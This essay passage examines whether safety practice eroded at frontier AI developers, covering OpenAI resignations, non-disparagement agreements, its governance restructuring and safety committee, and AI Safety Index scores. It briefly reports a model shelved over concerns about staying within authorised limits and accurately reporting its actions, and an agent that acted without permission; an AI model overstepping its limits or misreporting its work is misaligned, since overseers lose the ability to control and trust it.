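- Leike said his team was short of computing power, and Fortune's sources said the same in more detail.
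- Saunders told a Senate committee in September 2024 about the weaknesses that would have let engineers steal GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, said he had warned OpenAI's board that its security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI had dismissed him that April over an alleged leak, and it disputed many of his claims.
- Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage, who had helped to write OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits reasonable, said they had become too much for him.
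- Leike and Robinson both said that products came before care. They left more than two years apart and did different jobs, and people involved in testing GPT-4o and o3 also complained of haste.

Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner worked on the same team and had presumably discussed these matters, so their accounts are only partly independent. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, said she had resigned a few hours before she heard that Leike and Sutskever were leaving. She shared their concerns and suggested that OpenAI was creating divisions between its teams (Fortune, 2024).

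John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over alignment research after Leike, gave a contrary account when he left for Anthropic in August 2024. He said that he wasn't leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to investing in alignment. He may have been speaking tactfully, or the complaints in May may have led OpenAI to treat his work better than it had treated Leike's.

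Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then acknowledged that the tests had used an early version of the model and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft's admission makes Kokotajlo more credible, but the episode counts against a simple decline in safety practice, because a company was already skipping a safety check in 2022.

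In March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Brundage also criticised an OpenAI post about its approach to safety because he thought it inclined the company to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Barkett and colleagues see the same shift in the burden of proof at NASA. Most of the works they cite for that shift are less relevant to AI companies than Brundage's criticism, but he had left OpenAI months earlier and was interpreting a public document.

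### Non-disparagement agreements and dismissals

Until May 2024, many people leaving OpenAI had a strong reason to say nothing. Vox reported that the company's exit papers included a promise never to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed, and that anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company released most former employees from the agreements and said they could keep their shares.

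In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises. It dropped the practice and told those who had signed the agreements that they were free to criticise the company.

These agreements make it harder to tell whether practice declined. Some of the sharp rise in public criticism of OpenAI in mid-2024 must have come from people who had become free to speak, so the rise doesn't by itself show that practice had become worse. Former employees' silence in 2022 and 2023 is also poor evidence that they were satisfied.

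On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information but didn't disclose what they had shared or with whom. Any company might dismiss staff for this, and the information may have had nothing to do with a safety failure. Even so, the dismissals may discourage colleagues from contacting outside groups. California's whistleblower law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it does not clearly cover giving documents to a nonprofit.

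### Whether so many departures are unusual

People change jobs often in this industry, so some safety researchers would have left even if nothing was wrong. The best-known headcount is Kokotajlo's. He estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of AGI fell from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024, and Fortune (2025) repeated his claim that nearly half had gone. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67 percent of its recruits for two years, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic. At OpenAI's rate, about 18 percent leave each year, so a group of 30 would normally lose

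30 × 0.18 ≈ 5 people a year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the company had lost about 14 of its roughly 30 AGI safety staff. That is far more than ordinary turnover would explain, even if the estimate is off by a few people. But Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and his count of former colleagues depends on whose work he considered AGI safety. He also couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving.

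A net fall of this kind doesn't establish that OpenAI was doing less safety work, because other people worked on product safety and dangerous-capability testing, and their numbers may have grown. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. That could be true even if hardly anyone had left, since most people at a company that has grown many times over will be recent arrivals. Either way, few employees can remember how OpenAI worked in 2022, so anyone there is less likely to notice how far practice has moved since then.

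Former employees with grievances have more reason to speak publicly than those who left for a better salary or a new company, so those who speak are not a random sample of those who left. This bias weakens general complaints as evidence more than it weakens specific claims, such as the one about missing computing power, because the truth of a specific claim doesn't depend on who makes it.

Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic and continued their research there, so the industry kept their work but OpenAI lost their influence. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects when it delayed its next model, far more than the number of people who resigned in the cases described here. Newcomers may not have the standing to object to a launch, however, because a reputation that makes executives listen takes much longer to replace than a researcher's skills.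 Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left soon after the AGI Readiness team closed, regretted "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture", according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*.

Barkett and colleagues suggest making dissent depend less on reputation by requiring companies to record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and pass them to someone other than the managers responsible for the launch. Outsiders could then compare the objections with the answers, and would rely less on resignations to learn that anyone had objected.

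### The employees who stayed

Concern about safety persisted among remaining staff after the resignations. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Two years earlier, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, had signed a letter demanding the freedom to warn the public.

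Mowshowitz explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that supporters of the 2026 letter wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate pause. The letter was not a complaint that safety practice had deteriorated. One signatory, Dean Ball, envisioned a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Another, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent and wanted time for outside audits, better control of models and research into how they work. People with such different expectations could sign the same letter because it committed them to very little.

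The letter is still evidence of pressure against drift, because a company can't easily ignore employees it depends on. Nolan suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns. The security incidents alone would probably have been reason enough to pause, so it is hard to say how much the letter added.

On 8 October, Bengio (2026) called on employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He addressed the researchers he had trained, and admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. By the same reasoning, people who stay and say that all is well deserve some of the scepticism directed at those who resign.

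If many employees follow his advice at once, the companies may have to slow down because they can't replace them. If only a few do, the work will go on without the most cautious employees. Outside assessors would also lose the people most likely to tell them about problems.

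## OpenAI's change of governance from 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and the board gave in. OpenAI's unusual legal structure was meant to let the board put safety ahead of profit, but by the end of 2025 the company had replaced much of that structure. This matters for drift because the board can overrule everyone else at the company about a release, so a weaker board leaves fewer people able to resist commercial pressure.

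### The original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, because donations would not pay for the computers it needed. Investors could earn a profit, but only up to a cap, which for the first of them was 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If someone had invested $10 million and the stake had grown 150-fold, then

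value of the stake: $10 million × 150 = $1.5 billion

investor's maximum: $10 million × 100 = $1 billion

nonprofit's share: $1.5 billion − $1 billion = $0.5 billion.

If the stake had grown only 20-fold, the cap would have made no difference, so it did little to restrain ordinary commercial ambition. It was meant for a future in which OpenAI built AGI and became extraordinarily valuable.

The nonprofit board's control of the company was the stronger restraint. The directors owed their duty to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity. They had no obligation to make a profit for investors, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Investors could not elect or remove directors. On paper, the board could cancel a release or close the whole business, and shareholders could not stop it.

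### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them owned a stake in the company and were about to sell some of it at a high price, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty.

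The board agreed within five days to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two newcomers, including Bret Taylor as chair. Microsoft gained a non-voting seat. Altman regained his own seat in March 2024, and Microsoft gave up its seat that July.

The crisis did not change the board's legal powers. But any director who later considered stopping a valuable product would know that the staff and the largest investor could defeat the board if they objected strongly enough.

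The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would accept a decision made for safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even on her account, the board wasn't trying to stop a particular dangerous model. The board also explained the dismissal so badly that the employees who opposed it can hardly have known the reasons for it.

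### The safety committee, with Altman and then without him

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, as it began training a new model and shortly after the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned. Altman was one of the directors in charge of the committee, according to Reuters' *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024). The other members were three outside directors and five more employees (Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*), so staff outnumbered outsiders two to one. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations, but it had no power to stop any of the company's work.

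In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into a board oversight committee with the authority to delay a launch, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The change tightened oversight, and OpenAI made it more than a year before any public official required it. Although the committee's members were independent of management, they were hardly independent of the company, because they still sat on OpenAI's full board with Altman.

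### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would not control. A public benefit corporation must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders', but Ebrahim (2026), a scholar of nonprofits at Tufts University, points out that the corporation's board decides how to weigh them. The nonprofit would have received shares and run charitable programmes in areas such as health and education, but it would have lost its power to stop a release.

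OpenAI said it was restructuring because it needed far more capital than it had once imagined and investors wanted ordinary shares. Investors did put pressure on OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank, the Japanese company leading a $40 billion investment in 2025, could cut the total to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. In April 2025, former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers published an open letter urging them to step in, arguing that the nonprofit held control over OpenAI for the public and that no payment could make up for losing that control.

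On 5 May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Built In's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?* attributes the reversal to "fierce backlash". In September, Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that OpenAI could keep the nonprofit in control and still restructure to raise the capital it needed. If so, OpenAI had never needed to end that control to raise the money, and under its December plan the public would have given up more than investors required.

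### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, removing the caps on profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued that stake at roughly $130 billion. The foundation will get more of the company if it reaches a certain valuation. Microsoft received about 27 percent, along with access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 (Fortune, 2025), and employees and other investors own the rest.

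The Foundation controls the company through a special class of share, Class N, that lets it choose the directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still choose them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The agreement he reached with OpenAI, published by the California Department of Justice (2025), has several conditions that bear directly on releases:

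- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's.

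Delaware's conditions were similar. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also describes a promise to tell the attorney general in advance about significant governance changes.

The third condition is stronger than a typical safety framework because the committee can stop a model that has passed every test. The committee's power now rests on a contract and on agreements with two states, so OpenAI would find that power harder to withdraw than when only the board had granted it.

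The new structure also has large gaps. The board used to have a duty to consider only the mission in everything it did, but the new company's directors have that duty only on safety and security matters. OpenAI hasn't published how it separates these from ordinary business decisions, and a decision to launch in March instead of May, for example, might count as either.

The nonprofit can also give up its Class N shares if its board chooses. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a weakening of those shares, which gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto. The nonprofit's power to remove directors is less secure than some summaries suggest. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes its authority to appoint and remove directors as exclusive, but the California agreement uses the word "sole" only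 for appointing them. This leaves open whether shareholders can also remove directors.

The most obvious weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This slightly overstates the case, because the 2023 board tried to do so when it fired Sam Altman as chief executive. But Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond to questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent.

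The Foundation also has a great deal of money riding on OpenAI's success. At the end of 2025 its shares were worth about $140.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a delayed release lowered the company's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose

$140.2 billion × 0.01 ≈ $1.4 billion,

about 34 times the $41 million it gave away in grants that year. Its directors aren't supposed to weigh this when they make safety decisions. Still, a director who thinks of the money as future medical research could easily come to see a delay as bad for the mission too.

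### The wording of the mission

OpenAI's tax return for 2023 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, the mission is only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI released the 2024 return in November 2025, a month after the recapitalisation. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings year by year and found that OpenAI had deleted almost the whole statement. Fortune (2026) reported that Ebrahim was the first to notice the removal of "safely".

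This change is less serious than it looks, because the shorter sentence closely follows OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, and so wasn't invented for the restructuring. The California agreement also protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax return can't change. The loss of the phrase about financial return matters more, because the phrase described a structure that OpenAI was giving up.

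The Charter is still in force, and the new company had to adopt it. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI has given little indication of how it would apply this commitment today.

### Erosion or a public fight

The table gives the effect of each step on the power to stop a release.

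| Step | Who gained or lost power to stop a release |
|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal and return, Nov 2023 | The board kept its legal power, but staff and Microsoft showed they could defeat it |
| First safety committee, May 2024 | Nobody, since the committee only gave advice |
| Independent committee, Sep 2024 | The committee gained the power to delay a launch, and Altman lost his place on it |
| Plan to end nonprofit control, Dec 2024 | The nonprofit would have lost its power to the new company |
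| Reversal, May 2025 | The nonprofit kept its power |
| Recapitalisation, Oct 2025 | The committee's power gained legal backing, while investors' interests gained weight in other decisions |

The argument that OpenAI's structure eroded starts in 2015, when OpenAI was a charity that owed investors nothing. It took investors because donations were too small, then removed the caps on their returns because capped shares put investors off, and is now preparing to sell shares to the public. Each change met a real need for capital and looked modest compared with the one before. Together they produced a company with uncapped profits that is about three-quarters owned by others. Rasmussen would predict both the direction of these changes and the pressure behind them.

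The way OpenAI's governance changed is not typical of drift. It changed through a few large decisions, which people fought over in newspapers, open letters and meetings with public officials. The largest step toward the boundary was the December 2024 plan, which OpenAI withdrew after five months, and drift is seldom reversed like that. Outside pressure worked because state officials could have blocked the restructuring and OpenAI was running out of time to complete it.

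"Erosion" therefore describes the result fairly but the process poorly. The rescue is also easy to overrate, because the final agreement looks like a victory for the public when compared with the December plan. The critics who had campaigned against that plan still called the agreement a major loss. There is no evidence that OpenAI made an extreme proposal in order to settle for less, but the proposal did change the baseline against which many people judged the outcome.

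The new structure may be better for the narrower purpose of stopping a release. The 2023 board's most visible power was to dismiss the chief executive, and using it nearly destroyed the company. A committee that can hold back one model for a month has less power but can use it without provoking a revolt.

### The Musk lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the verdict was unanimous but advisory, and that the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case. The jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments, as Fortune (2026) points out. Musk said he would appeal.

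The verdict is thus no evidence that the restructuring was proper, but it does show one difficulty in challenging gradual change. According to The Free Press Journal, the time limit for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Such limits suit a sudden breach, but when an organisation changes step by step, an early objector may have little to complain about, and a later one may find that the time limit began running years before.

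### The committee's record in 2026

The trial produced the best evidence that the safety committee uses its power. Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the open letter of 2025, does not establish which models these were, how long the delays lasted or whether they came before the recapitalisation. Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a less encouraging account. He testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", a description that leaves out its committee's power to halt a release.

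The committee's role in the major events that followed is mostly unknown. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but nobody outside the company knows whether staff had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI discussed its safeguards at length two days before it released Astra and again on release day, but did not mention the committee either time. The committee presumably approved the launch, since it has the right to.

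OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September after internal tests raised concerns about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Stopping such a model is the committee's job, but it is unclear whether the committee or OpenAI's executives made the decision. If the executives did, the committee's power remains untested in a case where the two disagree.

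Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general in September. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more. It rated three as potentially broken: the duty to consider only the mission on safety, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The campaigners opposed the restructuring, and this influenced how they read the evidence. Their finding on safety, for instance, rests largely on the Hugging Face breach, and a serious mistake doesn't prove that directors put profit first. The more damaging result is that they often had to presume compliance, because so little about the committee's contract, budget or decisions is public.

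One of their complaints was addressed within days. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at CAISI, to its board and the safety committee. The Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he counts as the second independent director that the agreements required. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment therefore suggests that the company was not looking for a compliant director.

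He and Kolter are still only two of 11 directors. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, emphasises the others' business ties. About two months after the recapitalisation, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo personally owned shares. The two directors who joined in July run companies that are OpenAI customers. Under the California agreement, the company's own board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence. The review also notes that California is investigating the Hugging Face breach and could find out what the committee knew.

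A lack of information may limit the committee more than a lack of legal authority. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff, so it depends on OpenAI's employees to tell it what is going wrong. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed over an alleged leak, wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source of a leak to the press and said that the way their dismissal was handled had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, but two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and all three had done the kind of work that the committee would need to hear about before deciding whether to stop a model.

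## Change within companies and the entry of less cautious ones

OpenAI's safety committee can hold back an OpenAI model, but it has no authority over models from xAI or DeepSeek. If such companies are less careful, the industry's average caution falls when they enter the market or take customers from a more careful company, even if no company changes its practices. A fall in the average is evidence of drift only to the extent that it comes from changes within companies that operated throughout the period.

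### Splitting a change in the average

Economists have the same problem with productivity. A country's factories can become more productive on average because each one improves, because the best ones grow or because the worst ones close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, developed a way to separate these effects and tried it on Slovenian manufacturers. If safety scores take the place of productivity, the change in an industry's average is the sum of

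- the change in the simple average of the continuing companies, those present both times
- the effect of continuing companies gaining or losing market share
- the entrants' market share, multiplied by the gap between their average and the continuing companies' average at the end
- the market share of companies that left, multiplied by the gap between the continuing companies' average and theirs at the start.

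Melitz and Polanec compare entrants with the other companies in the same year. Comparing them with the average from before they entered would attribute to them some of the decline at existing companies.

Market share can matter a great deal. Suppose a developer that scores 2.5 for safety has 80 percent of the users, and one that scores 0.5 has the rest. Then the careless developer doubles its share:

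before: 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1

after: 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.7.

Neither company has changed its practice, but the average user now depends on a less careful developer.

### Eight continuing companies and one entrant

The Future of Life Institute has graded many of the same developers repeatedly, so its scores suit this kind of calculation. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff compiled evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They used public material up to 3 June and survey answers from five of the companies.

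Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas that matched their expertise, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, and averaged the six results.

The table also uses the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the summer and winter editions of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu AI.

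| Company | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 | Change since Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
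| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral AI | – | – | – | 0.33 | – |
| Simple average | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 | |

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the average fell by about 0.28. No company left the index, and a simple average gives every company the same weight, so only two parts of the formula apply. The scores of the eight continuing companies add up to 12.45 in the earlier edition and 11.14 in the later one:

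change inside continuing companies: (11.14 − 12.45) ÷ 8 ≈ −0.16

effect of adding Mistral: (11.47 ÷ 9) − (11.14 ÷ 8) ≈ −0.12.

Mistral's arrival accounts for about two-fifths of the fall. The rest came from declines within companies, mostly xAI and DeepSeek, which lost 1.07 points between them. The leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together lost 0.11.

Weighting the companies by size would probably make the decline look smaller. If the three leaders had 90 percent of the market in both editions and the other five continuing companies split the rest equally, the weighted average of the eight would have fallen by only about 0.06. But market share may not be the right weight. A small developer whose model can help build a biological weapon may be more dangerous than a large one whose model can't, in which case capability would be a better weight.

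Mistral is also a new entrant only in that the institute had not graded it before. Wan and colleagues had already scored it in 2024 for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The institute chooses companies partly by their models' ability, but it also wants at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The effect of adding Mistral therefore reflects a change in which companies the institute grades, and is little evidence of when a less cautious company joined the industry.

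### How much the scores can bear

A difference of a few hundredths of a point means almost nothing in this index. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. Two of the eight reviewers from December had left by July and one had joined, which could easily produce a change of that size. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

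The institute had also added two indicators to the current-harms grade, one on companies' responses to safety incidents and one on military use of their models. Reviewers therefore have new reasons to mark a company down for things it may have been doing for years.

Larger differences aren't always reliable either. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025, then lost most of the gain within eight months. In December, the institute listed as progress that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about severe risks and that the company had helped set standards for those risks. Those are modest improvements for such a large rise. By July 2026, DeepSeek's governance grade had fallen from D to F, though the reviewers reported no new governance failure and some found "not much to evaluate". The grade may have fallen only because the reviewers had become stricter about companies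 that disclose little.

Two of the other large score changes may partly reflect changes in disclosure. xAI returned the institute's survey in 2025 but not in 2026, and its score fell. Meta returned it in 2026 but not in 2025, and its score rose. Both companies' practice may also have changed, but reviewers can find more to credit when a company answers their questions.

The longer comparison is more informative. The average for all companies hardly moved between December 2024 and July 2026, going from 1.25 to 1.27, but this conceals two large effects that nearly cancel out:

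change inside the six original companies: 1.63 − 1.25 = +0.38

effect of adding Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral: 1.27 − 1.63 = −0.36.

The average score barely changed, but on the institute's own scoring, four of the six original companies rose by at least 0.46, xAI stayed about level (down 0.10), and Z.ai fell by 0.23.

The first edition used 42 indicators, and only four of its seven reviewers were still on the panel in 2026, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But OpenAI's rise of 0.96 is larger than any of the changes that look like noise. Even if some of the rise came from better disclosure, it is hard to reconcile with a simple account of the leading companies becoming steadily less careful.

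### The leaders' pause commitments

The leaders' scores have stayed nearly level since December despite changes in opposite directions. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from pause commitments. This retreat took place within established companies and was not a result of new companies joining the index. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

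Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− in the first edition after it ended its pause commitment. The reviewers credited the framework's detailed definitions, risk tiers and provision for outside reviews. A framework can gain detail while losing its most important promise, and a single grade combines both changes. Developers' revisions to their frameworks mostly followed the same pattern.

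Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, described the retreat more strongly in the Future of Life Institute's online summary, where he said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies don't go that far. Anthropic's, for example, still provides for delay in some circumstances. But Russell is right that none of the four now makes as firm a promise to stop as it once did.

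### Early and late signers of the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows a composition effect without the problem of changing reviewers, because it scored every company at the same time. The study divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 signatories, using evidence that companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

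The average was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent.

| Signed | Companies | Average score | Running average of all signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% | 53.3% |

The running average falls by almost 16 points as more companies join, even though no company's score changes. A government that keeps adding signatories to a voluntary pledge can expect a similar pattern, since the keenest companies tend to sign first.

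The gap doesn't establish that later signers were more reckless. Wang and colleagues doubted that it arose because the first group had more time to publish evidence, since both groups had had over 15 months. They suspected that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Many of the later signers, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, are not frontier developers, and a company that mainly builds on other companies' models has few weights of its own to protect. Inflection scored only 37 percent despite signing in the first group.

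The study counts only what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments didn't require disclosure. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it. The scores also cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether any company's compliance was getting better or worse. The study leaves out xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which had the lowest grades in the AI Safety Index, because they never signed the commitments.

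### xAI and Meta

xAI has the weakest record of the large American developers. It did improve in 2025, when it published a safety framework, and it has released some of its system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. But the reviewers in 2026 found no procedure connecting its capability thresholds to decisions about release, which they thought made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They saw no defined decision-maker and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company's evaluations had no data on whether its models could automate AI research. Reviewers also cited reports of people using Grok to produce sexual images of others, including minors, on a large scale.

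This record and the missing system card for Grok 4 suggest that the company never built up the usual practice, more than that it drifted away from it. Its score fell between the last two editions, which is some evidence of a later decline, but the unanswered survey makes it hard to say how much.

Meta, an older company, has a mixed record. It rose from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index after it ran more internal and external tests, described its threats in more detail and extended its bug bounties to catastrophic risks. Reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. But they criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds, giving its board no power over deployment and enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Meta's score in the transparency index had roughly halved the year before. The two indexes measure different things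 over different periods, so Meta may well have become less open about how it builds models and then more careful about testing them.

### Chinese developers and Mistral

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can run and modify them. None of the four had published a safety framework when the institute collected its evidence.

The Chinese companies' grades need careful interpretation because China relies less on voluntary promises. According to the Future of Life Institute's background notes for its reviewers, Chinese rules require companies to register algorithms, assess security before deployment, label AI-generated content and keep records of training data. Penalties can include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and suspension of the service. A Chinese developer without a framework may therefore face stricter legal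 duties than an American one with a long voluntary framework. But none of the duties in those notes sets a capability threshold for catastrophic risks, so it isn't clear that they serve the same purpose as a framework. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected the rules those companies operate under, and described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity".

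There are some improvements to set against this:

- Z.ai answered the survey in both of the last two editions. It also let outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship, which OpenAI's contracts with testers did not allow in 2025.
- Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. When one of its agents acted without permission, the reviewers thought the company had dealt with the problem properly.
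- DeepSeek contributed to standards for severe risks, though it still had no framework of its own.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which a developer can hardly do after publishing the weights. But the argument that businesses can add their own controls doesn't address malicious users, who will leave them out.

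Releasing open models also doesn't explain why Mistral discloses so little. In the 2025 transparency index, two other developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points. Mistral's score had fallen by 37 points since the year before, a loss of more than two-thirds. The index scored Mistral in both years, so the drop reflects a change within the company, apart from whatever the new criteria contributed.

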